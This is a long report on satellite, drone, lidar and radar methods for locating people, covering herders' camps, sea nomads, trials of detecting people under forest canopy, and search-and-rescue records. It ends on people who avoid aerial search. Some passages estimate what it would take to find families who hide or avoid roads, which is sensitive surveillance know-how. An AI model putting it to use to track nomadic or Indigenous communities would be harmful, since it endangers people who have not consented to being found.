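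Abandoned camps are the main source of false detections. In the Kenyan data, precision at 95% recall was 95% when the test excluded abandoned settlements and 74% when it included them. In another experiment, adding each location's distance from a river or road to the model's inputs improved precision, because herders tend to camp near both. Someone using such a model to find people who avoid roads would have to leave that input out.

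A search for pastoral settlements can begin with few labelled examples. In *Bootstrapping Rare Object Detection in High-Resolution Satellite Imagery*, Zaytar, Robinson and colleagues (2024) looked for bomas, the enclosures where East African herders keep livestock at night, in 4,300 km² of 0.5 m images from the Serengeti-Mara region. Only 2% of the image patches contained one. Their software sorted the patches by appearance and showed people the unusual ones first. With 300 labelled patches, this method reached an F1 score of 0.51, compared with 0.15 when patches were chosen at random. With 3,000 patches it reached 0.78. They checked the results against outlines from earlier mapping and did not visit the sites.

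### Dating a move

A long series of images can show roughly when a camp appeared. *Identification of temporary livestock enclosures in Kenya from multi-temporal PlanetScope imagery* (Vrieling, Fava and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of this on a 128 km² research station where herders move metal-fenced bomas every few days. A boma there is 15 to 25 m across and holds 100 to 150 cattle. Trampling and dung darken the ground in near-infrared light, so the software searched Planet's 3 m images for spots that became darker than the surrounding 213 m square and stayed darker.

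The researchers identified 107 bomas with known dates by putting GPS collars on four cows from different herds, comparing the cows' night-time positions with 0.5 m images, and visiting some sites. The software found 64% of these bomas and wrongly flagged 1% of random points elsewhere. Its true detection rate is probably lower, because the researchers used the same bomas to choose the best of 109,824 combinations of settings.

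The software found 81% of the bomas set up after more than 100 mm of rain in a month, compared with 42% of the others. Wet ground also produced false alarms along dirt roads and streams.

Even a successful detection gave only a rough date. The researchers counted a detection as correct if it fell within 30 days of the true period of use, although most bomas were used for 3 to 15 days. They did not try to date departures, because the dark patch can last for months after the herd leaves. The method is therefore better at reconstructing a herd's past route than at finding its current location.

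Larger camps are visible in free satellite images. In South Sudan, several owners keep their cattle together overnight in the dry season, and these communal camps stand out in Sentinel-2 images, according to *Predicting cattle camp locations in South Sudan from Sentinel 2 satellite imagery* by the Data Science Campus of Britain's Office for National Statistics. The team's software at first confused camps with dried riverbeds, so the team turned to neural networks to separate them.

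### Pasture, water and herds

Herders go where there is grass and water, and satellites can monitor both. *Spatial and Temporal Characteristics of Pastoral Mobility in the Far North Region* describes a yearly cycle of movement on the Logone floodplain in northern Cameroon. Herders arrive after the floods recede and the dry season begins, usually in November, and many stay until the rains return in June. More than 200,000 cattle graze there. Along the way, families stop briefly at transit camps and stay longer at others, so an occasional image is more likely to show the camps where they stay longer.

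*Computational Research on Mobile Pastoralism Using Agent-Based Modeling and Satellite Imagery* (Sakamoto, 2016) combines more than 100 satellite images of north-east Nigeria with simulations of herders moving in search of pasture. Persistent seasonal patterns appeared across the simulations. Such a model can help identify which areas to photograph in a given season, but it can't show where a particular family has gone.

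Counting animals is another way to estimate where herders are, and it works best where the animals stay in one place. *Spatial patterns of cattle densities across the Brazilian Amazon* used very high-resolution images covering 12,260 km² and combined two years of them to get enough coverage. That is reasonable for ranches, but with a migrating herd it would show the same animals in several places.

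Wildebeest counts show how large the errors can be with moving animals. *AI-based satellite survey offers independent assessment of migratory wildebeest numbers* gives a highest estimate of 533,137 in 4,047 km² of the Serengeti in 2023. Aerial surveys put the population at close to 1.3 million, which would require the same density over 10,000 km². The researchers suggest that herds may have spread beyond their usual range, and call for simultaneous satellite and aerial surveys to resolve the difference.

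### A camp that moves every three weeks

Suppose a camp moves every 21 days, up to 10 km each time, a satellite takes one sharp image of the whole district every 91 days, and analysts recognise the camp whenever the image is clear.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many sites does the camp use in a year? | About 17 |
| How many can the images show while occupied? | 4 |
| What is the chance of at least one clear sighting in a year, if 30% of images are clear? | 76% |
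| On a random day, what is the chance that the camp is still where the latest image showed it, if all images are clear? | 12% |
| How large an area could it have reached by the next image? | About 7,900 km² |

On average, an image shows a camp halfway through a stay, so the recorded position remains correct for about 10.5 of the next 91 days, or 12% of the time. The camp can move up to five times between images, so it could be anywhere within a 50 km radius.

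Quarterly images are good evidence that people live in the district, but they do not reliably show where those people are. After two years, the chance of at least one clear sighting is 94%. Old sites add to the evidence that people are present but make the occupied camp harder to identify, since an image may show several recently abandoned camps beside it.

Clear images every week would remove much of the uncertainty, because the latest position would be correct 83% of the time. The whole 7,900 km² search circle is only about 0.2% of the area that Vantor says it can image in a day at 30 cm. The camp is hard to locate mainly because nobody has ordered the images. The same search would be far less effective if trees covered the camp or its people kept no livestock.

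None of the pastoral studies followed a group of ordinary herding families through the same full year both on the ground and in images. The study of collared cows in Kenya comes closest, but the cows belonged to a research station whose staff decided when to move them. Most of the field evidence comes from open country in East Africa.

### Sea nomads

The Bajau live along the coasts of the southern Philippines, Malaysian Borneo and eastern Indonesia, and the Moken live among islands off Myanmar and Thailand. Both traditionally lived on boats for much of the year, but many families now live in houses, often on stilts over shallow water or a beach. A stilt house is as large as many huts on land, and an image with 0.5 m resolution should show its roof clearly against the water.

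Published maps may leave out a settlement built over a lagoon, because a filter for flooded ground like TEMPO's would remove many of its houses. Routine imaging can also skip the open ocean and some small islands.

Families living on boats are harder to find. A boat 10 m long and 2 m wide covers 20 by 4 pixels in a 0.5 m image, enough to recognise as a boat, but a family's home may look just like a fishing boat out for the day. In a 3 m image, the 10 m boat is about three pixels long and less than one wide. In a Sentinel-2 image it fills at most a fifth of one pixel, and a breaking wave can look similar.

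Radar works through cloud and in darkness, but wide coverage again reduces detail. In ICEYE's widest scans a single pixel can be longer than the boat, and its 30 km strips would show the boat as about three pixels. These figures are a best case, because a small wooden hull returns a weaker echo than a steel ship and can disappear among the echoes from waves. Small boats also rarely carry the radio transponders that identify large ships, so a searcher can't check a faint echo against a list of known vessels.

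Boats also leave no lasting mark on the water, so an image of the sea shows only the boats present when it was taken, whereas a herder's abandoned camp can reveal a route months later. A boat that can travel 50 km in a day can reach as large an area in that day as the herders in the example could in a quarter. Searchers would do better to watch the places where families come ashore for fresh water, trade or shelter from storms.

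## Field trials of sensing under forest canopy

Herders' camps are visible from above because little grows over them. Trees hide forest dwellers, so satellites mostly detect them by the clearings they make. Since 2020, researchers have found people lying under closed forest canopy by combining many aerial images taken through small gaps in the leaves. The trials went well, but none covered more than a few hectares.

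### Why leaves hide people

Leaves absorb or reflect most of the light that reaches them, so a colour camera above a forest mainly records treetops. The thermal cameras that drones carry have the same problem, because they detect wavelengths of roughly 8 to 14 micrometres, at which a leaf is almost opaque. A leaf absorbs heat from a body below and radiates according to its own temperature, so the camera records the temperature of the leaf. Light and heat from the ground reach the camera mostly through gaps in the canopy.

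If canopy gaps make up 10% of a pixel in a thermal image and skin at 33°C shows through them, the pixel appears about 2°C warmer than those around it when the leaves are at 13°C. When the sun has warmed the leaves to 31°C, the difference is only 0.2°C. Leaves in the same crown can easily differ by a degree or two, so a 0.2°C difference would not be enough to distinguish a person from a warm branch.

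*Detecting 'poachers' with drones* (Hambrecht, Brown and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments in the open woodland of western Tanzania that measured how tree cover affects the detection of people from the air. The researchers placed 10 to 20 volunteers at known spots, flew drones over them at heights of 70 and 100 m, and had three analysts look for them in the images. In the best-fitting statistical model, going from open sky to complete cover cut the odds of detection by a factor of about 12 in thermal images and 88 in colour images. The odds in thermal images also fell by about 4% for every metre between the person and the centre line of the flight. The researchers concluded that neither camera detects people under thick vegetation.

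Doull, Chalmers and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation of the Factors Affecting ‘Poacher’ Detection with Drones*, returned to the same site with a drone that hovered at 50 m over a plot 30 m square. Analysts detected volunteers 69% of the time in thermal images and 40% in colour images. These averages include volunteers standing in the open, so the rates under dense cover were lower. Software detected volunteers in thermal images 73% of the time, but it also reported about one false person per image, often a warm rock.

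Doull and colleagues flew the thermal camera only at dawn and dusk, because earlier work had shown that hot surroundings hide people at midday. Dawn was better than dusk, probably because rocks and trees were still warm in the evening. Hambrecht and colleagues write that colour cameras do better than thermal ones in the heat of the day, but they flew only at dawn or dusk, so they did not test this.

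Research on animals supports the preference for cool hours. *Evaluating Thermal Infrared Drone Flight Parameters on Spider Monkey Detection* explains that sunlit leaves and branches can become as warm as the monkeys, and recommends flying at night or around dawn and dusk. Heavy cloud can also make daytime flights useful. *Drone-Based Thermal Imaging in the Detection of Wildlife Carcasses and Disease Management* reports better detection of dead wild boar in forest at dawn or under cloud, and where more than 30% of the canopy was open.

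### How airborne optical sectioning works

Airborne optical sectioning combines many poor views of the forest floor into one better view. Oliver Bimber's group at Johannes Kepler University in Linz, Austria, developed it and has run most of the trials.

A drone takes many images of the same patch of forest from slightly different positions. Software works out the camera's position and direction for each image, projects the images onto the forest floor so that each spot on the ground lines up across them, and averages the results.

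When a drone's photographs are aligned on the ground and averaged, leaves blur because they are closer to the camera. If the drone flies at 35 m and a leaf hangs 15 m above the ground, the point on the ground that the leaf covers shifts by 15 ÷ (35 − 15) = 0.75 m for every metre the drone moves sideways. Over a flight path 30 m long, the leaf smears across more than 22 m of the averaged image, while a person lying still stays in one place. *The Forest Is No Longer a Hiding Place*, an article explaining the technique, compares the result to a photograph taken through a lens as wide as the flight path, which would focus sharply on the ground and blur everything above it.

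Averaging many views weakens the person's signal, but it weakens the clutter from leaves more. Suppose leaf temperatures vary by about 2°C from place to place, a person is 20°C warmer than the leaves, and 10% of the views reach the person through gaps. In the average, the person appears 2°C warmer than the surroundings. If the views are independent, averaging 25 of them reduces the leaf variation to 2 ÷ √25 = 0.4°C, one-fifth of the person's signal. If the person is only 2°C warmer than the leaves, reaching the same ratio takes 2,500 views.

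Averaging can work even when no single image shows a recognisable person, whereas the repeated-look formula in search theory requires at least one view good enough for detection. Averaging still fails where no view reaches the ground. With a single drone, the person must also stay still while the drone collects the images, and small errors in the camera's direction can blur the person as much as the leaves.

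### The trials in Austria and Germany

For *Search and Rescue with Airborne Optical Sectioning* (2020), Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber asked volunteers to lie in random poses under trees near Linz. On a typical flight, the drone spent about 10 minutes over a 30 m by 30 m square and took about 360 thermal images from 30 to 35 m up. The researchers trained the detection software almost entirely on people lying in a meadow, then tested it on ten forest flights.

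| Forest | People present | People found |
|---|---|---|
| Conifer | 23 | 23 |
| Broadleaf | 22 | 21 |
| Mixed | 12 | 9 |
| All | 57 | 53 |

Recall was 93%. The software also reported two false detections, one of which was a dog, so precision was 96%. The 57 cases are not fully independent, because six of the ten flights were made in pairs, each pair covering almost the same patch on the same day. The flights with people took place in October and November, when broadleaf trees in Austria are losing their leaves.

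On single images, similar software had a recall of 50% and a precision of 25%. Since a drone takes hundreds of images, the software might still detect most people at least once, but it averaged about five false detections per image, or around 1,900 in a flight with 360 images. Over an empty conifer stand in direct April sunlight, it averaged 18 false detections per image, while the combined image of the same stand produced none.

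A year later the group put the whole process on board the drone. In *An autonomous drone for search and rescue in forests*, Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber (2021) reported that it found 38 of 42 hidden people in 17 experiments. The drone flew in straight lines instead of scanning a full square, and needed about a tenth as many images as before. On preset paths it found 30 of 34 people. In the other experiments it could change course to check a possible detection, and it found all eight people. The overall detection rate was 90%, but with samples this small the true rate could plausibly be between about 78% and 96%.

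Vision Systems Design's *Autonomous search-and-rescue drone sees through forest canopies* reports that the drone flew over several types of forest, in weather that included clear skies and rain. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, report that eight flights covered about 6 hectares at a height of about 35 m and a speed of 1 m per second. They call the trial's result the strongest they know of for detecting people under forest canopy, but note that the trial did not include warm conditions, heights of 100 m or more, or larger areas.

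The group next used several drones at once, so that a person could move without blurring the image. Amala Arokia Nathan, Strand and colleagues (2024), in *An Autonomous Drone Swarm for Detecting and Tracking Anomalies among Dense Vegetation*, flew six drones at 45 to 55 m, just above the treetops. Software marks pixels in each image that are unusually warm or unusually coloured for their surroundings, then combines these marks instead of the images themselves. When one cluster stands out at least twice as strongly as any other, the drones gather around it and keep adjusting their positions to see it better.

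Compass errors of only a few degrees can misalign the images and could have ruined this process. Trying ten possible values for each of the eight unknown quantities of a five-drone swarm would mean testing 100 million combinations. The researchers instead add every candidate version of each image to the average, 80 in all. The correct versions reinforce one another and the wrong ones mostly blur away, but the resulting position is less precise.

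The swarm averaged a precision of 93.2%, a recall of 95.9% and a position error of 0.39 m, but these averages include an experiment in which it followed a car through meadow and sparse forest. When it followed two people walking side by side through dense forest, precision and recall were both 92.3% and the position error was 0.53 m. These figures measure how steadily the swarm tracked a single target over 56 rounds of images, so they can't be compared with the share of hidden people found in the earlier trials.

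In the swarm's search test, the drones followed a guide drone, which a person flew by remote control, to two areas of dense forest shortly before sunrise. They found a person lying down in one and a person standing in the other, and a human operator confirmed both detections from the images. The dense-forest results are based on detections of four people. The system looks for whatever is most unusual, so in a forest with large animals the drones might well gather over a deer instead of a person.

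| Trial | Forest | Area and flying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Conifer, broadleaf and mixed, near Linz | Plots 30 m square, about 10 minutes each | 53 of 57 people found |
| 2021 | Several types | About 6 hectares over eight flights | 38 of 42 people found |
| Swarm, search | Dense | Two areas that an operator chose | Both people found |
| Swarm, tracking | Dense | One walk, 56 rounds of images | Two people followed, with brief losses |

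### Colour cameras and new locations

Some of the 2026 work uses ordinary colour cameras, which do not depend on a person being warmer than the forest. In *Under-Canopy Terrain Reconstruction in Dense Forests*, Sheffer, Pinchover and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on the colour photographs from the 2020 Austrian flights to model the forest in three dimensions. They then removed the canopy from the model to produce a picture of the ground. The process took less than 25 minutes per patch on a laptop with a powerful graphics processor.

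The detector found 34 people and reported 18 false ones. One flight was too dark for the method to work, and the other flights had 55 people, so it found about 62% of them. The reported score looks better, at 80.5% average precision (a measure that combines precision and recall), partly because it leaves out people in broadleaf and mixed forest whom the reconstruction never revealed. The thermal method scored 92.2%. The method also needs a great many photographs. Removing a quarter of them lowered the score from 80% to 35%.

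Venkat and Anjali filmed a trail and the edge of a wood with colour cameras from heights of up to 117 m, without using any method for removing leaves. A standard detector's 16 strongest detections included a walking person in up to 92% of frames, but a motionless person in earth-toned clothing in at most 7.5%. Colour images can therefore miss people even where few trees cover them.

The researchers also used existing data sets to test how the software performs in new places. They set its sensitivity at one location to produce a chosen false-alarm rate, then applied it to other locations, where the rate rose to between 1.7 and 3.4 times the target. Nearly all the results for airborne optical sectioning come from one group working in central Europe, so reliability would probably drop in a similar way during a search in an unfamiliar forest.

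### Lidar

A lidar survey sends out millions of laser pulses, some of which can pass through gaps in the foliage. Jain and Kothari (2026), in *Multimodal Object Detection Under Sparse Forest-Canopy Occlusion*, tested whether enough get through to reveal an object the size of a person. They aimed a tripod-mounted laser scanner at a white foam board, which reflects laser light well, behind about 30 cm of vegetation. The scan contained 29 million points, but too few came from the board to make out its shape. A second scan, looking down through trees from a high vantage point, mapped the upper canopy but recorded very little beneath it.

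The result is discouraging for finding people, though it comes from one scanner on the ground. An aircraft scans each tree from many angles, so its pulses have more chances to pass through a gap. Jain and Kothari suggest that other wavelengths or shorter distances might also work better. They tested airborne optical sectioning on computer-generated forest, so their test adds little to the Austrian trials.

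Aircraft lidar has worked well for finding ancient structures under forest canopy. In 2022, Heiko Prümers and colleagues described lidar surveys of about 200 km² in the Bolivian Amazon that revealed towns with earth platforms, pyramids and causeways. Two of the towns covered more than 100 hectares each. In 2023, a team led by Vinicius Peripato reported on lidar data for 5,315 km² of Amazonia, less than 0.1% of the region. They found 24 previously unrecorded earthworks and estimated that more than 10,000 remain hidden under the forest.

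These structures are much easier to detect than people because they are larger. If an aircraft sends 20 pulses to each square metre and 3% of them reach the ground, the result is 0.6 ground points per square metre.

| Target | Area | Expected points |
|---|---|---|
| Circular earthwork 100 m across | about 7,850 m² | about 4,700 |
| Hut 6 m wide | 36 m² | about 22 |
| Person lying down | about 0.6 m² | 0.4 |

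Under these assumptions, there is a 30% chance that at least one pulse hits the person, and a single point could equally have come from a log or a stone. Earthworks also stay in place for centuries, so surveyors can fly in the best season and return if the first data are too sparse. A hut is an intermediate case. Twenty-two points on a flat or evenly sloping surface could suggest a roof, but archaeologists usually run software that keeps only the bare ground, which would remove the roof along with the vegetation. Someone looking for inhabited houses would have to process the data differently.

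Cost depends heavily on how large and remote the area is. At an assumed $200 per square kilometre, a survey of 5,000 km² would cost $1 million, and one of the whole Amazon forest, about 5.5 million km², $1.1 billion. The Amazon figure is about 20 times the 2014 price of high-resolution satellite images for the same area.

### Radar

Longer radio waves pass through leaves and small branches more easily than the roughly 3 cm waves that most commercial radar satellites use. ESA's Biomass satellite, launched in April 2025, uses a wavelength of about 70 cm. Its radar reaches the trunks and the ground, and ESA uses it to estimate how much wood, and therefore carbon, the world's forests hold.

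The Biomass satellite cannot show individual huts. A radar's ability to separate objects by distance depends on its bandwidth, the range of frequencies it uses, and international rules allow satellites only 6 MHz at this wavelength. The finest separation along the line of sight is the speed of light divided by twice the bandwidth, or 25 m. At the satellite's steep viewing angle, this becomes 50 to 60 m on the ground. A hut 6 m wide would fill about 1% of a cell 50 by 60 m, and its echo would be lost among those from nearby tree trunks. The satellite's main maps use cells 200 m wide. It also does not image Europe or North America, where its signal could interfere with American radars that track objects in space.

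Aircraft radars can use a wider range of frequencies than satellite radars and so produce sharper images. In the best-known public test, Swedish researchers flew a radar with wavelengths of about 3 to 15 m over 25 military vehicles in a forest in northern Sweden. By comparing images from flights before and after the vehicles moved, their software detected about 97% of them with fewer than one false alarm per square kilometre. Vehicles are large and made of metal, whereas a person is much smaller than these wavelengths and reflects them weakly, and a thatched hut contains little that would stand out from trees. The method also needs an image taken before the target arrived.

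Another approach is to detect movement. Rong, Gutierrez and colleagues (2020), in *Non-Contact Vital Signs Detection with UAV-Borne Radars*, review small radars that detect the few millimetres by which a chest rises and falls with each breath. Their own drone detected the breathing of a person covered with bedding and someone walking behind a wall. To measure a heartbeat, it had to hover close above the person's chest, and its own movement disturbed the signal. The prototypes worked in the open and through building materials. In a forest, leaves moving in the wind would disturb the signal further, and a radar that has to be this close could check a suspected location but not search a whole forest.

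### From test plots to tropical forest

Airborne optical sectioning is probably harder in tropical rainforest than in the forests near Linz. Only about 1 or 2% of sunlight reaches the floor of a dense rainforest, and the trees keep most of their leaves all year. Warm nights also reduce the thermal contrast between a person and the vegetation.

In the earlier averaging example, the averaged signal was 2°C in the cool temperate case. If skin is 8°C warmer than the leaves and 2% of views reach the person, the signal falls to 0.16°C. With leaves that vary by 2°C, a drone would then need about 3,900 independent views, instead of 25, for the person to stand out by the same factor of five. Leaf temperatures are more even at night. If they vary by only 0.5°C, about 240 views would be enough, fewer than the Austrian drone took of each plot in 2020. The method could therefore still work in tropical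 forest, but probably only during the coolest hours and with slow, dense imaging.

Adding views may help less than this calculation suggests. Sheffer and colleagues cite earlier thermal work in which the benefit levelled off after 20 to 25 views, which could happen if neighbouring views pass through the same gaps. Nobody in these studies tested the method in rainforest. The Tanzanian experiments are the closest evidence, but the trees there are more widely spaced, and neither team combined images to remove the leaves.

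Searching a large area also takes far more flying than the trials did. The 2021 drone covered 6 hectares in eight flights, or about 0.75 hectares per flight. At that rate, 1,000 km² would take about 133,000 flights. Drones that spent all their time searching could improve on this. One that imaged a strip 30 m wide at 1 m per second would cover about 0.11 km² an hour and need about 9,300 hours for 1,000 km². A thousand such drones flying for two hours around each dawn could finish in five days if they lost no time to travel between areas, bad weather or changing batteries. One rescue team could not manage this, but an operator with a very large fleet might.

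Such a search would still produce false alarms. Venkat and Anjali report one false alert on the 2021 drone's preset paths. If those paths covered about 6 hectares of forest, the rate was roughly 17 per square kilometre, or 17,000 over 1,000 km². Because this estimate rests on a single event, the true rate could be many times lower or higher. Rainforest also has more warm animals than a test plot near a city. Checking each alert from another angle, as the 2021 drone did, would remove many false alerts but add flying time.

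The volunteers in these trials imitated lost or injured hikers, and families who live in a forest would look different from above. A roof blocks the body heat of a sleeping family, so the method would miss them at the hours when it works best. But they probably have a fire, and even a brief glimpse of its flames through the leaves would stand out far more than a body. None of the published experiments included occupied houses, fires or rainforest trees, so they don't show which effect matters more.

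## Records of drone searches for lost people

Rescue teams regularly search for one person in rough country, the task the forest trials imitated. They usually know roughly where the person last was, and the person usually wants their help. Without these advantages, the same equipment would probably find fewer people.

According to *A retrospective analysis of mission reports in the national Swedish Police Registry*, Swedish police recorded 1,543 mountain rescue missions from 2018 to 2022 and classed 314 (20%) as searches. Helicopters took part in 59% of all missions.

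### How a drone search runs

Nilsen's *Norwegian Police Drone Search Techniques in SAR Operations* describes how Norwegian police plan a search. Planners mark the missing person's last known position and draw rings around it, using an international database of more than 50,000 incidents. In past cases involving similar people, searchers found 25% within the inner ring and 75% within the outer one. Planners also mark paths, roads, streams and places such as cabins, because lost people are often found along or near them. Searchers generally start at the centre and work outwards.

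The drone first climbs and turns in place, which may reveal someone in the open. If it doesn't, the pilot flies a pattern of lines 100 m above the ground. The thermal camera points steeply down and slightly forward, so it films each point on the ground from a range of angles, and a person hidden behind a boulder at one angle may be visible at another. Each pixel covers about 9 cm, which makes an adult's shoulders 5 or 6 pixels wide. By Johnson's rules this is enough for detection but not for recognition, and pilots use the colour camera to check warm spots.

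Parallel lines 50 m apart are enough for open ground, but in dense vegetation the pilot covers the area from four directions. At 3 m per second, the parallel lines cover about 0.5 km² an hour and the four-way pattern about 0.16 km², not counting time for turns and battery changes. A Colorado rescuer says in Scientific American's *Drones Are Doing the Dirty, Dangerous Work of Search and Rescue* that a drone with a good view above the tree line can cover almost 2.6 km² an hour.

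Norwegian police drones found 6 missing people between the start of a trial in 2019 and the national rollout in late 2022, then 63 in 2023. Finds per pilot rose from 0.11 to 0.88 a year. Nilsen's unit had introduced new search techniques in between, but he calls the link between these and the increase anecdotal, because the cameras had also improved and police could now fly drones beyond the pilot's sight. He does not report the number of searches, so the figures don't give a success rate. He says the probability of detection still needs proper measurement.

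### Drone teams against ground teams

*Drone Efficacy Study* (Eyerman, Crispino and colleagues, 2018) was a randomised trial that assigned 52 rescuers to 13 teams of four, eight with drones and five without. The teams had an hour to find an empty yellow and black rescue suit, placed where a hiker might have fallen in hilly country in Ireland and Wales.

| | Teams with drones | Teams without drones |
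|---|---|---|
| Searches | 30 | 20 |
| Suit found | 23 (77%) | 17 (85%) |
| Average time in 19 matched pairs of searches | 19.7 minutes | 22.9 minutes |

Both differences are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the gap in success runs from 15 percentage points in favour of drones to 29 points in favour of ground teams. The real uncertainty is larger because the same few teams produced all 50 results. DJI, a drone manufacturer, helped to run the study. The European Emergency Number Association, another partner, announced it under the headline *Drones help search and rescue teams find victims faster, new study shows*, which omits the drones' lower success rate.

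The weather was too warm for the drones' thermal cameras, the suit was hard to see in full sun, and the drone teams had no standard search method and reported many false finds. Drones were useful for ruling places out. In an earlier trial in the Italian mountains, which Eyerman and colleagues also describe, a drone team in woodland took as long as searchers on foot but halved the effort by excluding areas.

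Other comparisons also suggest that drones save labour more reliably than they improve detection. *Investigating Methods for Integrating Unmanned Aerial Systems in Search and Rescue Operations* reports a field test in which a traditional ground group found more objects than a group using drone images, but needed more person-hours. *Drone Applications for Emergency and Urgent Care*, a systematic review, identified three studies in which groups with drones reached victims sooner and covered more ground. But such comparisons can include the effects of other equipment. *The potential use of unmanned aircraft systems (drones)* (2018) compared searchers on foot with a team that had both a drone and a snowmobile, so the snowmobile could account for some of any time saved.

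### Misses by people and by software

People who review drone photographs miss many of the people in them. *Rethinking Drone-Based Search and Rescue with Aerial Person Detection* (2021) cites earlier work in which the average reviewer found 68% of the people in a set of images, with 59% precision, and took 33 seconds per image. Those figures are for batches of fewer than about 200 images, and performance fell as reviewers tired.

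The same paper reports that software far exceeds the human average, but test scores like these can be misleading. Many tests use HERIDAL, a set of photographs from mountain search exercises. Venkat and Anjali found that 66 of the 103 test images in one published version of the set were exact copies of training images. When they removed the copies and tested a standard detector only on locations it had not seen, it found 45% of the people and made 0.87 false detections per image. When a second program on the ground rescored the detector's 16 best candidates from each image, the share of people found rose to 54%.

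Clothing and light also make a large difference. In Venkat and Anjali's own footage, the detector rarely found a motionless person in earth tones, but from 90 m it found one in a bright vest in up to 100% of samples. *AegisBench* (2026) tested three types of detector on HERIDAL and a similar dataset under the conditions of real disasters, and all three found nobody in low light. This result applies to colour images, not thermal ones.

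*Unusual-Object Detection in Color Video for Wilderness Search and Rescue* (Thornton, 2010) reports a test of software that highlights oddly coloured objects in video. Volunteers watching video of a simulated search found more of the relevant objects with the highlighting, without a significant rise in false detections.

Patricia Wu-Murad, a 60-year-old hiker, disappeared on a mountain trail in Japan in April 2023. According to *Improving Drone Imagery For Computer Vision/Machine Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue* (2023), the local authorities searched for three days with helicopters and dogs but decided against drones because of the dense trees. Her family then hired private teams, whose drones collected 98.9 GB of images and video. People examined these by eye and with software that looks for chosen colours, but found no sign of her.

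Researchers also ran a person detector and other software on 18,759 frames from Japan. The detector had found 84% of the people in HERIDAL, with a precision of 79%. *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR* (2023) reports that in the Japanese images the detector missed members of the search team and mistook rocks and tree limbs for people. Wu-Murad was still missing when the researchers wrote. Nobody knows whether she appears in any of the frames, so the failure to find her does not measure the detector's recall. The missed searchers are better evidence of its recall because they were definitely in the images.

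### Forty days in the Colombian rainforest

On 1 May 2023 a small plane carrying seven people crashed in the rainforest of southern Colombia. The three adults died, including the mother of the four Indigenous children on board, who were aged 13, 9, 4 and 11 months. Kazinform's *4 indigenous children missing for 40 days in Amazon jungle found alive* reports that the children began wandering through the forest to look for help.

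The army found several signs that the children were alive. On 17 May soldiers found a shelter made of sticks and branches, and a dog found scissors and hair ties, according to Channels TV. President Gustavo Petro announced the children's rescue that day, before they had been found. About three weeks after the crash, soldiers found nappies and shoes and believed they had passed within 100 m of the children. They narrowed the search to 20 km², but rain and trees up to 40 m tall made the work difficult. The searchers broadcast a message from the children's grandmother, in their language, telling them to stay where they were.

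On 9 June, special forces soldiers and Indigenous guides found all four children alive. People involved in the search told Michigan Public (2023) that modern technology and Indigenous knowledge had both contributed. General Pedro Sánchez, who led the operation, credited the Indigenous searchers with finding the children, according to Gulf Times' *Children lost for 40 days after plane crash in Colombian Amazon*.

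Search theory helps explain why soldiers could come so close to the children and miss them. In the dense American forest where Koester and colleagues tested searchers on foot, the sweep width for an adult in inconspicuous clothing was 17 m. At that width, searchers would have to walk about 1,200 km through the 20 km² to have a 63% chance of finding someone who stayed still. These children were smaller than adults and had been moving. Following the trail of objects they dropped helped more than searching from the air.

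### The red helmet on Monviso

Nicola Ivaldo, a 64-year-old doctor, disappeared in September 2024 on Monviso, a 3,841 m mountain in the Italian Alps. Data from his phone pointed to the north face. According to ExplorersWeb's *AI Solves the Mystery of Missing Italian Climber*, the search area there was 183 hectares of steep terrain and hanging glaciers, too dangerous to search on foot.

On 29 July 2025 the Italian mountain rescue corps flew two drones over the face and took about 2,600 photographs in five hours. Software checked them in one afternoon and marked "suspicious spots", according to NDTV's *Hiker missing for nearly a year found after AI spots his helmet*. One of these, a few red pixels, was Ivaldo's helmet. Advnture's *The future of mountain rescue* reports that bad weather delayed the rescuers for a few days before a helicopter recovered his body.

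At 33 seconds per image, one person would have needed about 24 hours to look through the photographs and would have grown increasingly tired. But the software had an unusually easy target, because a red helmet stands out against grey rock and ice, and no trees covered it. The phone data mattered at least as much as the software, because the drones covered only about 0.37 km² an hour. At that rate, photographing 1,000 km² of mountains would have taken about 2,700 hours.

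### Searches that nobody counts

Stories like Ivaldo's spread because the missing person was found. When EENA announced the 2018 trial, it quoted a DJI manager who said that drones had rescued at least 160 people worldwide, but that count leaves out failed searches. If drones joined 100 searches and found the missing person in 20, and newspapers reported 15 of the successes and 5 of the failures, readers would see a success rate of 75%.

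Counts of finds can also overstate or understate how much drones help. Some of the people drones find would have walked out or met a ground team anyway. But *AegisBench* notes that most missing people turn up within the first day, so a drone team that arrives later gets the harder cases. The distance rings that planners draw have a similar bias, because a database can record how far a lost person travelled only if someone found them.

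Controlled trials avoid these problems because the organisers know where the target is and record every failure. However, they place the target inside the search area, and real searchers can't be sure the missing person is in the area they search.

### People who hide, and searches with no starting point

In April 2025 a man murdered a family in the German village of Weitefeld and, police believed, fled into a forest of 60 km². More than a thousand officers searched for him with helicopters and drones. After three weeks the authorities concluded that he was probably dead, and a research aircraft photographed 25 km² at a resolution of about 4 cm per pixel. Amala Arokia Nathan, Gessner and colleagues (2026) report in *An aerial color image anomaly dataset for search missions* that 160 volunteers then examined 10,659 images of a 10 km² priority zone. They marked 405 objects that looked out of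 place, and police checked the 238 that seemed relevant, but none led to the suspect.

Software did poorly on the same images. Neural networks detected fewer than 30% of the volunteers' finds, with a precision below 3.5%. Simpler methods based on colour statistics detected nearly all of them, but with a precision below 0.75%. The comparison favours the volunteers because the test counted only objects that they had found, and nobody had trained the networks on forest images.

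In August the man's body turned up in a field about 200 m beyond the end of the flight plan. He had died in an underground water pipe, and heavy rain later washed his body out. Better image review would not have found him, because he was underground and probably outside the photographed area.

Planning from past cases also becomes less reliable when people hide, because the statistics describe people who got lost. Without a last known position, the planner cannot draw distance rings at all. Suppose 75% of lost hikers are within 3 km of their last known position. That circle covers 28 km², and one drone flying the Norwegian four-way pattern would need about 175 hours to search it. If the person could be anywhere in a forest of 10,000 km², the same drone would need about 46,000 hours to search 75% of it.

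A thousand drones flying eight hours a day could do that in about six days, but checking the results could well take longer. At the rate of relevant finds in the Weitefeld priority zone, about 24 per square kilometre, the search would produce roughly 180,000 places to check, though drones could rule out many of them by flying lower.

People who live in a forest for months are easier to detect than a man in a pipe, because they need shelter and leave more traces. The Weitefeld volunteers spotted huts, tents and possible improvised shelters among the trees, some partly hidden by vegetation.

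## Insurgents, fugitives and families who avoided aerial search

The murder suspect at Weitefeld hid from aircraft for a short time, but other people have done so for years or decades. The evidence about them is uneven because much of it comes from the forces that searched for them, and nobody measured a probability of detection. The evidence is more useful for learning what eventually gave these people away.

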